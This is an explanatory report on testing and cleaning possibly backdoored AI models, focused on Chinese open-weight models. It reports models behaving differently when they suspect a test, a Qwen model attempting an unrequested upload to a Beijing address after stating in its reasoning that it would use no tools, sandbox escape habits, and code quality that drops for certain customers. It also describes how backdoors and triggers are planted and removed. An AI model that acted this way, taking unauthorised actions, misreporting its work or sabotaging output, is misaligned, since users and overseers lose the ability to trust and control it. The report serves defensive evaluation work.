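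Models also don't reliably recognize when they are being tested. A model that is wrong about its surroundings, like the Claude model that took the real internet for a simulation, might hold back in real work or show its full ability in a test.

Besides making the test look realistic, someone with the weights can try to suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reports finding patterns of internal activity linked to this suspicion and suppressing them while the model worked. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often. A captor could do the same during a test of ability and see whether the score rises. A fall would be hard to interpret, because suppressing internal activity can also damage a model.

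A captor can add noise to the model, train probes, retrain it on the test itself, and start again from an untouched copy whenever an experiment ruins it. An outside tester who reaches a model through the developer's service usually can't do any of this. The tester sees only answers, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning, and has to rely on the methods that did worst in the British game.

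## What have tests of Chinese models found?

Testing a Chinese open-weight model is much like testing a captured one. Outsiders don't know whether there is anything to find, and a tester who notices something strange still has to work out whether the developer intended it.

The best-known tests have found weak safeguards, political bias, code that seems worse when written for certain customers, and one unexplained attempt to send a file to Beijing. They have not shown that any Chinese developer planted a backdoor. Most of the testers stood to gain from unfavorable results.

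### Weak safeguards and party narratives

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Besides ability, it tested how vulnerable the models were to jailbreaking and agent hijacking, and how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's version of disputed subjects. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to both attacks than the American models, and they repeated the Party's version more often.

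Only the party narratives point to the Chinese state, and the reason for them is publicly known. Chinese law requires AI models to reflect "Core Socialist Values", according to *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a report from the American defence contractor Booz Allen. A government that wanted secret control over a model would gain little from making it vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaks, because its rivals could exploit those weaknesses just as easily. A lack of safety training is therefore a likelier cause of these weaknesses than sabotage.

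CAISI's assignment to evaluate Chinese models is political, but other testers can repeat this kind of test. Their later results vary a lot by developer. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research tried a three-year-old jailbreak called "Do Anything Now" on several models. It worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Qwen3.6-Max or Kimi K2.6.

F5, a security vendor, scores models on how well they resist jailbreaks and hidden instructions. In July 2026 Claude Sonnet 5 led with 93, a large Qwen3.5 model scored 81, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 47. The gap between the two Chinese models was almost three times the gap between Qwen and Claude, so an assessor can't infer much about a model's safeguards from the country it comes from.

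### Politically loaded words and insecure code

A subtler possibility is that a model does worse work for people its developer's government dislikes. In November 2025, CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, studied whether politically loaded words in a request lead to insecure code, even when the words are irrelevant to the programming task.

According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, CrowdStrike found that such words affected the average quality of the code but not every answer. The same request can therefore produce a refusal on one attempt and flawed code on the next. The backdoors in most test models, by contrast, respond to their trigger nearly every time.

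It also makes the effect easy to miss. Booz Allen says most companies try each kind of prompt only once before approving a model. Such a company might see one good program for each customer and conclude that the model treats them all alike.

### Booz Allen's study

In May 2026 Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and an American one, Claude Opus 4.6. Each request combined a programming task with a short description of the customer, such as "for a United States federal agency". There were 27 customer conditions, including one with no customer. Some named American organisations, and others named a Chinese government agency, a Uyghur human rights group or an affiliate of Islamic State. A local restaurant and a football fan site served as neutral customers.

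Booz Allen gave the models eight tasks. In four, the models had to write new software, such as a page for processing PayPal payments. In three, they had to add to existing software, and in one they had to find ten security flaws that the testers had planted in a program. Booz Allen ran the tasks in English and Mandarin, but its published findings cover only the English prompts.

The main comparison was between requests for a US federal agency and requests that named no customer. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 130 percent higher for the agency. The other Chinese models showed much smaller increases or none. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose, one by 20 percent and the other by 5 percent, and Kimi K2.5's did not change. Claude's score fell by 18 percent.

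In Booz Allen's summary, three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the American government. Those three include a model with an increase of 5 percent, though the study gives no margin of error or significance test for any of the five models.

A rough calculation suggests that the Qwen result deserves to be taken seriously and that the smaller changes may be noise. Suppose a model writes 15 programs for each customer and 15 with no customer, with an average of two flaws per program, and the flaws occur independently. The programs with no customer would contain about 30 flaws. A 20 percent increase would bring the agency's total to 36, but chance alone typically produces a difference of about eight between two totals of this size. A 130 percent increase would bring it to 69, which chance would very rarely produce. These numbers are illustrative, and the real uncertainty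 is probably larger because one bad design decision can cause several flaws. Another reason to suspect noise in the smaller changes is that Claude's decrease, which nobody has attributed to deliberate favouritism towards federal agencies, is almost as large as the bigger of the two small increases.

Booz Allen also scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, which it attributes to refusals. Its main report mentions "more than 2,800 trials" and does not explain why this differs from 3,389. Five models, eight tasks and 27 conditions make 1,080 combinations in English alone, so the scored runs could not have covered every combination. Booz Allen repeated what it calls key tests up to 15 times, which would have left even fewer runs for the rest.

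Refusals can leave fewer programs to compare and also distort the comparison. If a model refuses the more sensitive jobs for one customer but accepts them for another, the programs scored for each customer will come from different mixes of jobs.

### Was it because the customer was American?

Even if Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for a US federal agency than when no customer is named, that wouldn't show that nationality is the reason. Mentioning any government might lead a model to build a more elaborate program, with more places for something to go wrong.

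A better comparison would be with another country's government. Booz Allen included a Chinese central government agency among its 27 conditions but has published no vulnerability score for it. The case for anti-American sabotage would fail if Qwen wrote equally poor code for that agency, and would be much stronger if its code for the agency were as good as its code for a restaurant.

The study also used longer descriptions, called personas, which differ in even more ways. The neutral persona is a senior software engineer with a project to build. The American one works for a defence contractor on classified systems, belongs to a team that takes pride in secure code, and has to meet several named security standards. A difference in results between these two could come from the employer, the secrecy, the type of software or the talk of security. The Chinese persona is an engineer at a telecommunications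 company. Booz Allen wrote a closer American match for it, with the same kind of job under American standards, but does not report separate results for that pair.

Booz Allen has an interest in the outcome. It works for the American government, promotes its own tools for testing models, and recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. But it also says that it saw no model insert a backdoor and has no proof that the flaws were intentional. These admissions are more credible because they weaken its case for a ban.

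### Refusals and the Russian controls

The evidence on refusals is better because Booz Allen compared requests that differed in little except the country. It wrote 20 requests for software that American agencies might want, most of them in pairs. For example, one request was for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and its partner was for a tool to detect Cozy Bear, a Russian one. A model that refuses both may refuse this kind of work in general, but one that refuses only the request about China is treating China as a special case.

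Booz Allen reports that every Chinese model refused the China-related version of each request and accepted the Russian version "in all cases". But in its chart, the highest average refusal rate for any model on the China-related tasks is 80 percent. The list of requests also contains only nine complete pairs, plus two requests about China with no Russian equivalent. The selective refusals are probably real, but less consistent than Booz Allen reports.

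DeepSeek V4-Pro declined to write code for a Falun Gong organisation, and its written reasoning cited China's ban on the movement. Kimi K2.5 also cited Chinese law when it refused, but its code for the US agency was no worse than usual. Political refusals and insecure code can therefore occur separately, and finding one in a captured model is not evidence of the other.

One MiniMax example suggests how they might sometimes be connected. The task involved air defence and missile data. The model's reasoning included a rule against helping with military work and arguments for and against refusing, but it wrote the code anyway. The code had six imports of packages that don't exist, and an automated scanner found more problems in it than in any of MiniMax's other answers to provocative requests. The conflict between the rule and the request may have made the code worse. But this is a single example,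 and a ban on military work isn't unique to Chinese models.

### The Qwen upload attempt

The most disputed case began in October 2026 with a routine test. The Canadian AI company Cohere was running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model released that August, on a set of security tasks from Microsoft. One task was to write a rule for detecting malicious programs that a computer downloads into a temporary folder and then runs.

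The model instead listed the files in the temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and read the network settings, according to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026). It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. Nothing left the machine because the sandbox had no outside connection.

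Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reports that just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. That looks like deception, but it could also be confusion. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, notes that the same reasoning referred to an earlier conversation that never took place.

Cohere found this in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across its tests. When Cohere reran the task, the model wrote a correct rule. Cohere calculated that a service running ten million agent steps a week could still produce up to 100 such calls in that time.

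Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells its own models to governments, so it stands to gain if officials distrust free Chinese ones. But it published the record of the incident and a script so that others could examine the behaviour, and said it could not tell whether the upload was deliberate or left over from training.

### Action, destination and intent

In *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, Wes (2026) separates three claims that are easily confused. The first is that the model tried to upload something without being asked, the second is that it favored a particular address in Beijing, and the third and most serious is that somebody built it to do so. Wes concludes that the evidence supports the claim of an unsafe action but does not prove a backdoor.

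The best-supported finding is that the model issued a network command the task did not call for. The command was unauthorised regardless of where the address was. Cornelißen reports the objection that Cohere has published only one such record, which ends before the result of the command. That makes it hard to judge how common the behaviour is, but one record is enough to show that it can happen.

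The destination is much less certain. The security company Check Point gave the model the recorded command up to just before the address and let it complete the command. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) reports 64 replays. According to Wes, the model produced 52 different destinations, some of which were invalid or looked like local network addresses.

A model with one fixed address built into it should have repeated that address far more often. The result therefore counts against the simplest kind of backdoor, in which a certain context reliably triggers sending data to one server. It doesn't rule out a backdoor that needs some other condition, or one that uses many addresses.

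The replays also can't show how often the model decides to upload something, because they start after that decision. By then, the command already contains the upload instruction and the text to send, and lacks only an address. Measuring that rate would require running the original task from the beginning many thousands of times.

Cohere's follow-up experiments have the same limitation. Its researchers gave the model the start of a command and collected hundreds of completions at each step. Between 23 and 36 percent of the completions used an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When the researchers added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent. The share with an address on Cohere's watchlist, most often an Alibaba file service, rose from 0.5 to 23 percent.

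These percentages measure something different from the rate of one in 100,000, so they are less alarming than they look beside it. A command with an option for saving a download needs an address to download from, so most models would probably supply one. Check Point also found that a detail as small as the order in which a command checked for two common transfer tools, curl and wget, changed how often the model went on to use curl to contact the network.

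Nobody has published the same experiments on models from other companies. If an American model filled in an Amazon address just as readily, Qwen's preference for Alibaba would seem much less sinister.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Cohere's clean second run says almost nothing about a behaviour this rare. If the behaviour appears with probability p on each run, the chance of never seeing it in n independent runs is:

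chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95 percent sure that the behaviour is rarer than p, a tester needs enough clean runs to bring this chance down to 5 percent. For small values of p, the answer is close to:

clean runs needed = 3 ÷ p

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A tester needs about 300,000 runs without seeing a behaviour to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that it occurs once in 100,000 runs. A behaviour that occurs at that rate would still have a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the first 100,000 runs.

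| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The holder of the weights can do this many runs. At one minute each, 300,000 runs would take 208 days one after another, or about two days on 100 copies of the model. Testing through a developer's service would cost more and might attract attention.

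Cohere's own estimate is probably less precise than it sounds. If it came from one upload attempt in 100,000 calls, for instance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 18,000 and one in four million. Testers would need even more calls to learn where the model sends files when nobody has started the command for it. At one attempt per 100,000 calls, collecting 20 such examples would take about two million calls.

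The rule of three works for accidents that can happen in any run, and only under the conditions tested. Repeating one task 300,000 times gives a good estimate for that task but little information about others. The rule does not work when an attacker chooses when the failure happens. If a backdoor responds to a date or a ministry's name, 300,000 runs without that trigger will show no sign of it, and the behaviour could still appear every time the trigger occurs in real use.

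Detecting a change in average code quality requires far fewer samples. A few hundred programs for each customer could show whether Qwen3-Coder's flaws really double. The tester would need to choose the comparison beforehand, because Booz Allen's 26 customers and five models allow 130 comparisons with the no-customer condition. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would make six or seven of them seem significant.

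### Was any of it deliberate?

There are four main explanations for strange behaviour in these models, and each leads to different expectations:

| Explanation | What a tester should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| Deliberate design | The behaviour helps an attacker, for example by sending valuable data to an address someone controls |
| Side effect of censorship training | Quality falls most on subjects that China censors, and improves when the censorship is removed |
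| Leftover habit from training | The model uses the services its developer used in training, whatever the task |
| Chance | The effect shrinks or disappears when someone repeats the test with many more runs |

The best explanation so far for the upload is a habit left over from training. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated work environments and reward them for completing tasks. Сизов (2026) explains in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* that if Alibaba's simulations often saved files to its own cloud storage, the model could have learned to do the same. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said that his company had seen its own models pick up odd habits in training, including creative attempts to escape their sandboxes. Such a habit would explain the harmless test string, the preference for Alibaba addresses and the many invented ones.

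The storage address is weak evidence of deliberate theft. According to Cornelißen, the technology publication VentureBeat looked for it and found nothing there, though nobody has established whether it existed during the test. A thief would also have little use for a placeholder, but a careful one might send it first to test the connection, and the model did check whether the connection worked.

Censorship training is a poor explanation for this case, because nothing in the task was political. It is a more plausible explanation for CrowdStrike's results, since training a model to avoid certain groups could also make it less careful when it does work for them, even if nobody wanted insecure code. Censorship training explains Booz Allen's Qwen result less well, because a US federal agency is not a forbidden subject in China.

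The Beijing address is weaker evidence of a plant than people tend to think. By Bayes' theorem, evidence changes the odds of a plant only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. An Alibaba address is roughly as likely from a habit learned on Alibaba's computers as from an Alibaba backdoor, so it barely changes the odds. The missing storage address is more informative. For illustration, if someone started with odds of 1 to 50 and thought a missing address was five times as likely with a leftover habit as with a plant, the odds of a plant would fall to 1 to 250.

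The easiest and most useful way to separate the explanations further would be to run models from several companies through Cohere's task in the same sandbox. If each occasionally tried to use its own developer's cloud, that would strongly favour leftover habits. A tester could also fill the sandbox with realistic fake secrets, such as passwords, and connect it to a fake server that accepts every upload. A model built to steal should choose the passwords over the test string, and might keep uploading after the first success.

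To investigate why a model writes insecure code, the assessor could compare it with a version from before its political training, if the developer has published one. Otherwise, the assessor might be able to weaken the party-alignment feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in another Qwen model and measure whether the code improves. An improvement would suggest that the flaws are a side effect of censorship training. If the flaws remained and affected only American agencies, sabotage would be more plausible.

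None of these experiments could show what anyone intended. Even a reliable backdoor with a working server in Beijing might be the work of the developer, a government agency, one employee, or an outsider who had poisoned the training data. To find out which, an investigator would need the training files, the developer's internal messages, or the account records for the server. Alibaba has its own training files and messages, as well as the account records for any address on its cloud. By October 27, it had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register about the incident.

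## Can a suspect model be cleaned?

An assessor who can't find a backdoor may still be able to remove it, because some kinds of retraining damage hidden behaviour even when nobody knows the trigger. Reinstalling a computer's operating system similarly removes malware that no scanner found, but it starts from a clean copy, which the holder of a captured model rarely has.

Evidence on cleaning comes from small test models with planted backdoors and from Chinese open-weight models that companies have retrained to remove political censorship.

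### Methods that do not need the trigger

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model further on good examples, in the hope that behaviour the examples never reinforce will fade. The model loses little ability if the examples are varied. But training on examples without the trigger does little to change how the model behaves when the trigger appears, and some of Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their backdoors through this kind of training.

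Pruning removes parts of the network. In fine-pruning, a 2018 method for image classifiers, the defender runs clean inputs through the model, deletes the units that barely activate, and fine-tunes the rest to repair the damage. This should work well against a backdoor like the one Zeng and colleagues hid in seven almost inactive neurons. But a unit that barely activates on the defender's inputs may be needed for a rare language or an obscure branch of chemistry, so the model can lose abilities that nobody thought to test. An attacker who expects pruning can also put the backdoor in units the model needs for ordinary tasks.

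Merging replaces or dilutes some of the suspect model's weights with those of a clean relative. The two models share most of their general ability, but only one has the backdoor, so the merged model may keep the ability and lose the backdoor. It may also lose whatever the suspect model did better than its relative. Both models need a common ancestor, because the units of unrelated models don't correspond. A company that downloaded a fine-tuned Llama can easily find a relative, but someone who stole a rival's unreleased flagship model probably can't.

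Unlearning trains a model to drop one behaviour or body of knowledge while keeping its usual answers on everything else. It is more precise than general fine-tuning, so it should reduce the model's abilities less, but someone has to specify what the model should forget. That makes it better suited to removing political censorship, which anyone can see, than an unknown backdoor.

The most drastic method is distillation, which abandons the suspect model's weights and trains a fresh model on its answers. If the trigger never appears in the prompts, the fresh model should see no examples of the backdoor. But the fresh model will usually be weaker than the original, and the holder has to pay to generate the answers and train on them.

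### How Locphylax works

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents Locphylax, a defense designed for a defender who doesn't know what triggers the original backdoor, what the backdoor does or how the attacker planted it. Locphylax begins by planting two more backdoors in the compromised model.

In their main example, the researchers first played the attacker. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, which was classifying short texts as positive or negative, to begin its answer with "Aha" whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". They then switched to the defender's side:

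1. They trained the model to answer "What can I say" to prompts containing either of two new triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". They mixed in ordinary examples so that it would keep working normally.
2. During the same training, they pushed the model's internal activity for the two new triggers closer together in the last layer.
3. The old trigger was drawn in as well. Prompts containing it now produced similar activity in the last layer, and the model tended to give the new response instead of the old one.
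4. They retrained the model to give correct answers to prompts containing the new triggers. Because the old trigger now worked in much the same way, this largely disabled it too.

The first two steps use a single formula for the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

total loss = error on ordinary and triggered examples + α × spread of the triggered activity

The spread measures how far each triggered example's activity is from the average for each new trigger. The multiplier α keeps the two parts of the formula at a similar size.

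Lin and colleagues explain the effect as overwriting, in which the new training is strong enough to replace the old response. They tested this by disabling parts of the model's attention mechanism, called heads, one at a time. Disabling one head in the most important layers reduced the old backdoor's success by about 40 percent on average before the new backdoors were added, and by about 94 percent afterwards. The most important layer also moved from layer 18 to layer 4, the same one the new backdoors used. The old backdoor evidently now depended on the same parts of the network as the new ones.

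The table shows how often the original trigger still worked after cleaning, averaged over triggers consisting of a word, a sentence and a paragraph:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Attention distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| PDB | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
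| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Fine-Mixing merges models and then fine-tunes the result. PDB, an earlier method, also adds the defender's own backdoor. Attention distillation retrains the compromised model itself, so we can infer little from its poor results about training a fresh one.

Locphylax averaged 4.41 percent across the three models, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within half a percent of the original. It also reduced backdoors planted by editing the weights directly, or by rewarding bad behaviour in training, to between 0 and 8.25 percent. The paper's abstract gives its lead over older methods as 28.1 percent or more, but that figure seems to exclude Fine-Mixing, which was only about 14 percentage points behind.

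A rate of 4.41 percent can still be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, 20 attempts would give about a 59 percent chance of at least one success. The models were also small, and the triggers in the main comparison were fixed text. Two planted phrases might not draw in a trigger that the model has to infer or a loyalty that slightly affects every answer.

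Plain fine-tuning can work against one trigger and fail against another, so a single success can be misleading. On Mistral, it reduced the one-word trigger's success rate from 90 percent to under 2 percent, but the paragraph-long trigger still worked every time.

### Removing political censorship

Censorship is easier to remove than an unknown backdoor because the holder can see it and collect examples of better answers. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Experts listed about 300 censored topics. Perplexity used the list to find some 40,000 prompts in several languages and paired them with factual answers for the retraining. The company reported that the new model answered sensitive questions freely and reasoned as well as the original.

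More recent efforts report similar success. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares seven model families before and after post-training and concludes that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, which may help explain this success. If so, a holder who also has the model from before that stage could replace the developer's post-training with their own.

Interpretic AI, which publishes modified models, changed the weights of Qwen3.8-27B directly. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that the original model censored its answers to 98 of 113 sensitive questions asked in Chinese, and the modified one censored four. Another language model judged the answers, and Interpretic cautions that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct.

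### Hirundo's work on Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo, a company that sells model cleaning, tested whether removing a model's political alignment would also change the code it writes. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes how the company had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service thousands of times, changing only the phrase that named the customer. The service let users sign up, log in and store a secret. This comparison was more tightly controlled than the one in Booz Allen's related study.

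The public benchmark BaxBench then ran ready-made exploits against each working app, and Hirundo counted an app as hackable if at least one succeeded. Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, reports that a code scanner flagged two of 1,840 apps, while the attacks succeeded against 1,144.

Hirundo then used what it calls behavioural unlearning to train the model to drop its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and repeated the experiment. Hirundo says this training included no programming tasks and none of the customer descriptions.

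| Comparison | Original model | Cleaned model |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable apps: US v Chinese defence contractor | 70% v 59% | 56% v 55% |
| Apps leaking private data: Hong Kong democracy group v neutral customer | 47% v 37% | 26% v 30% |
| Hackable apps when told to write secure code: US contractor v neutral customer | 74% v 59% | 49% v 48% |

Each model built 190 apps for each named customer and 380 for neutral ones. The last comparison was smaller, with 70 for the US contractor and 140 for neutral customers. On Hirundo's own test of 500 political questions, the share of censored or biased answers fell from 46.6 to 4 percent. The cleaned model built working apps about as often as the original on ten other programming tasks.

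The samples are too small to establish Hirundo's conclusion that all three gaps disappeared. If all 190 apps for each contractor counted, the one-point gap after cleaning has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so nearly all of the original 11-point gap could still be there. By the same rough calculation, chance alone would produce a change at least as large as this ten-point drop about one time in six. For the Hong Kong comparison, chance would produce a change at least as large as the one observed only about one time in 50. All three gaps also shrank, so the cleaning probably had some effect.

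It is less clear what changed in the model. The share of leaking apps also fell for neutral customers, from 37 to 30 percent, though removing a bias against Beijing's opponents should not have affected them. The retraining may have improved the model's coding in general and narrowed the gaps as a side effect. Hirundo could test this by using the same method to remove unrelated knowledge, such as cooking, from another copy of the model and checking whether the gaps narrow in that copy too.

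*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* summarises further limits from the study's appendix. Hirundo tested one model on one task, chosen from 11 because it showed the clearest gap in a small sample. In another comparison, the cleaned model still had a significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral customer. The study also can't determine whether anyone planted the original gaps, and no outside replication had appeared by November 1.

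Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that the findings suit Hirundo's business and that even the better results were poor. More than half of the apps the cleaned model wrote for each contractor were still hackable, so a buyer would need other security checks anyway.

Hirundo presents earlier findings of this kind as early evidence of backdoors, but Uren notes that CrowdStrike itself suggested a side effect of political training. Hirundo's result fits CrowdStrike's explanation somewhat better, because a backdoor planted separately from the political training would be less likely to disappear along with the effects of that training.

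### Training a fresh model on the answers

A fresh model trained on a suspect model's answers can inherit traits that nobody can see in those answers, even though it doesn't inherit the suspect model's weights. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent afterwards, although an assessor who read all the training data would have found only numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a similar set-up in which the teacher is obsessed with cats.

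The effect generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If the two models start from the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's answers also tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, which can transfer unrelated traits. A student with different starting weights needs different changes to learn the same answers, and those changes don't carry the trait.

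A captor with its own base model should therefore be safe from this particular effect. One that plans to use a public base model, such as Llama, should first check that the captured model isn't descended from it, using the tests that compare weights. Even a shared base may be less dangerous than it seems. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small additions to a model instead of all its weights.

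However, a student built on a different base can still learn traits that are visible in the suspect model's answers, such as writing insecure code or slightly favouring one country in its advice. The captor can reduce this risk by leaving politics and customers' names out of the prompts and discarding code that fails a security test, but it can only filter out problems it knows how to recognise.

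### Removed or only hidden?

Lin and colleagues could measure whether Locphylax had removed the backdoor because they knew the original trigger. A captor doesn't know that trigger, so may see the same good behaviour before and after cleaning whether or not the backdoor is gone.

Even a visible behaviour can disappear from tests and remain in the weights. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 resisted attempts to bring back the censorship, but that a quantized copy again gave refusals in line with the party's positions. Rounding the weights had undone some of Perplexity's retraining, so the retraining had suppressed at least part of the censorship without erasing it.

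Another check, similar to Kane and colleagues' method for finding hidden behaviour, is to retrain the cleaned model on a few examples of the old behaviour. If it learns the behaviour faster than a similar model that never had it, the cleaning probably only hid the behaviour. Deeb and Roger (2024) used a related test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They made models forget a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts, and the models recovered most of the others.

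Training a fresh model can make the removal of an ability more lasting. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues made a model unlearn an ability, then trained a new model with random starting weights on the unlearned model's outputs. The new model relearned the ability much more slowly than the unlearned model did. This works because the suppressed ability stays behind in the old weights, but it takes far more computing than fine-tuning.

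None of these checks works directly on an unknown backdoor, since the holder doesn't know which behaviour to look for or relearn. The holder can instead test the cleaning method. One team plants several kinds of backdoor in a copy of the captured model, and another cleans the copy without being told the triggers. If the planted backdoors survive, the holder has no reason to trust the method on the original. If they disappear, the method works on backdoors added to a finished model, but those may be easier to remove than backdoors the developer trained in from the start.

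The holder should also finish scanning the model before cleaning it. Microsoft's scanner depends on poisoned examples that the model has memorised, and cleaning could erase those examples while leaving the backdoor in place.

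## What can an unverified model safely be used for?

No scan, audit or cleaning method can fully clear a captured model, so the holder has to decide what to do with one that may still be hiding something. The answer depends mainly on how much damage a hidden fault could do and whether anyone would catch it first. A rough formula combines the two:

expected loss = number of answers × chance that an answer is harmful × chance that the check misses it × cost of a miss

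The holder doesn't know how likely a harmful answer is, and an attacker can make one certain on a chosen day. But the holder does decide which jobs to give the model and how carefully to check the results. The table puts the main uses in rough order of risk, starting with the safest:

| Use | What a hidden fault could do | How the holder can check |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the model | Give a false picture of the rival's progress | Compare the results with other intelligence |
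| Learning its owner's methods | Waste time and computing on a false lead | Try the method in a small training run |
| Offline work with checkable answers | Very little, if the check is sound | Use a proof checker, or put the answer back into the equation |
| Drafting text | Slant advice or leave out an important fact | Have an expert read it, though omissions are hard to spot |
| Writing code | Leave a security flaw in a product for years | Review, test and attack the code, which still misses some flaws |
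| Acting with tools | Leak, alter or delete data within seconds | Limit what the model can reach, since review often comes too late |
| Running critical systems | Cut off power or endanger lives | Almost no check is fast enough |

The order is approximate. Code that draws one chart for an internal meeting is less risky than a briefing paper for a trade negotiation, because a model with a secret loyalty could do lasting harm by leaving facts out of the paper.

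### A formal proof

Mathematicians write formal proofs in a language such as Lean so that a small program called the kernel can check every step. The kernel applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof. A hostile model could waste the holder's time with bad proofs, but it could not get an invalid step past a sound kernel.

The holder still has to write the statement the model will prove, including its definitions. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its login system never reveals a password. If the model writes the definitions, it could define "reveal" so narrowly that the proof is correct but the system is unsafe.

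A Lean file can also run code while the computer processes it, and that code could attack the machine or record a theorem that the kernel never checked. The holder should process the file in a sandbox, recheck the finished proof with a separate program, and look at which assumptions the proof relies on. With those precautions, the chance of accepting a false proof and the expected loss are both close to zero, even if the model is hostile in every answer.

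Some calculations are easy to check. If a model finds the factors of a huge number, anyone can multiply them to check the answer. But a simulation of a new aircraft wing may take as much work to check as to run, so a task isn't safe to give an unverified model just because it's offline and mathematical.

### An electricity network

At the other extreme, suppose a company lets a model open and close switches in a regional electricity network, making one decision a minute, or 525,600 a year. Even if the model had passed 300,000 realistic tests without a fault, a fault rate of one in 100,000 would still be plausible by the rule of three. At that rate, the company could expect about five dangerous decisions a year.

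This estimate covers only accidents. An attacker with a backdoor could wait for the coldest evening in January. If neighbouring companies ran copies of the same model, their networks could fail at the same moment, leaving them unable to send each other spare power as they normally would.

Asking a person to approve each decision would not help much, because someone who sees 1,440 sound decisions a day will soon stop reading them closely. After a few years, the company might also have no staff who could run the network without the model.

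*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by American and Australian cybersecurity agencies with several partners, advises operators of this kind of system to keep people responsible for safety and to plan for AI failures.

The company could still use the model for a different job, such as drafting next month's maintenance schedule. Engineers could then test the schedule in their usual simulation software before anyone carries it out. The automatic devices that cut the current in an emergency should work without the model. A sabotaged schedule might then cost money but would be unlikely to cause a blackout.

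### Safeguards for text, code and tools

Most practical uses fall between these extremes, and ordinary security measures can make them safer. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from the NSA and agencies in five countries, recommends inspecting imported models in a separate secure area, limiting access, logging inputs and outputs, and being able to revert quickly to a known good version. This advice suits an unverified model because it doesn't depend on knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

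The most useful measure is to run the model on a machine that cannot send anything to the outside world. This blocked the upload when Cohere's copy of Qwen tried to send a file to Beijing, and Cohere did not need to know why the model had tried.

A model's answers can leak data even if the machine it runs on is offline. Many chat windows load images automatically. A model could write an image address that contains a customer's name, and the reader's browser would send the name to whoever owns the address. Showing answers as plain text prevents this.

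The holder should also keep passwords, keys and unnecessary personal details out of prompts. Removing the names of people and organisations also helps because a name can be a trigger. In a webinar about their study, Booz Allen's researchers said that developers often tell a model who the customer is, particularly at start-ups. They were replying to a critic who had said that real developers wouldn't. Names are harder to remove than they might seem because they also appear in file paths, comments and email addresses.

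The main safeguard for text the model produces is a reader who knows the subject and has seen the original documents. Someone who reads only the model's summary of a contract can't notice a missing clause. It also helps to give the same task to a model from an unrelated supplier and check where the two disagree.

Code needs a more thorough review because it may run for years with access that the model never had. In the webinar, Booz Allen compared the flawed code in its study to a castle wall built with weak mortar rather than one with a secret gate. A reviewer who looks only for backdoors would miss these flaws. Automated scanners may miss them too. In Hirundo's experiment, one scanner missed the flaws in nearly all the hackable apps. The holder should therefore test the finished program by attacking it, and could have a trusted developer write the login and encryption code.

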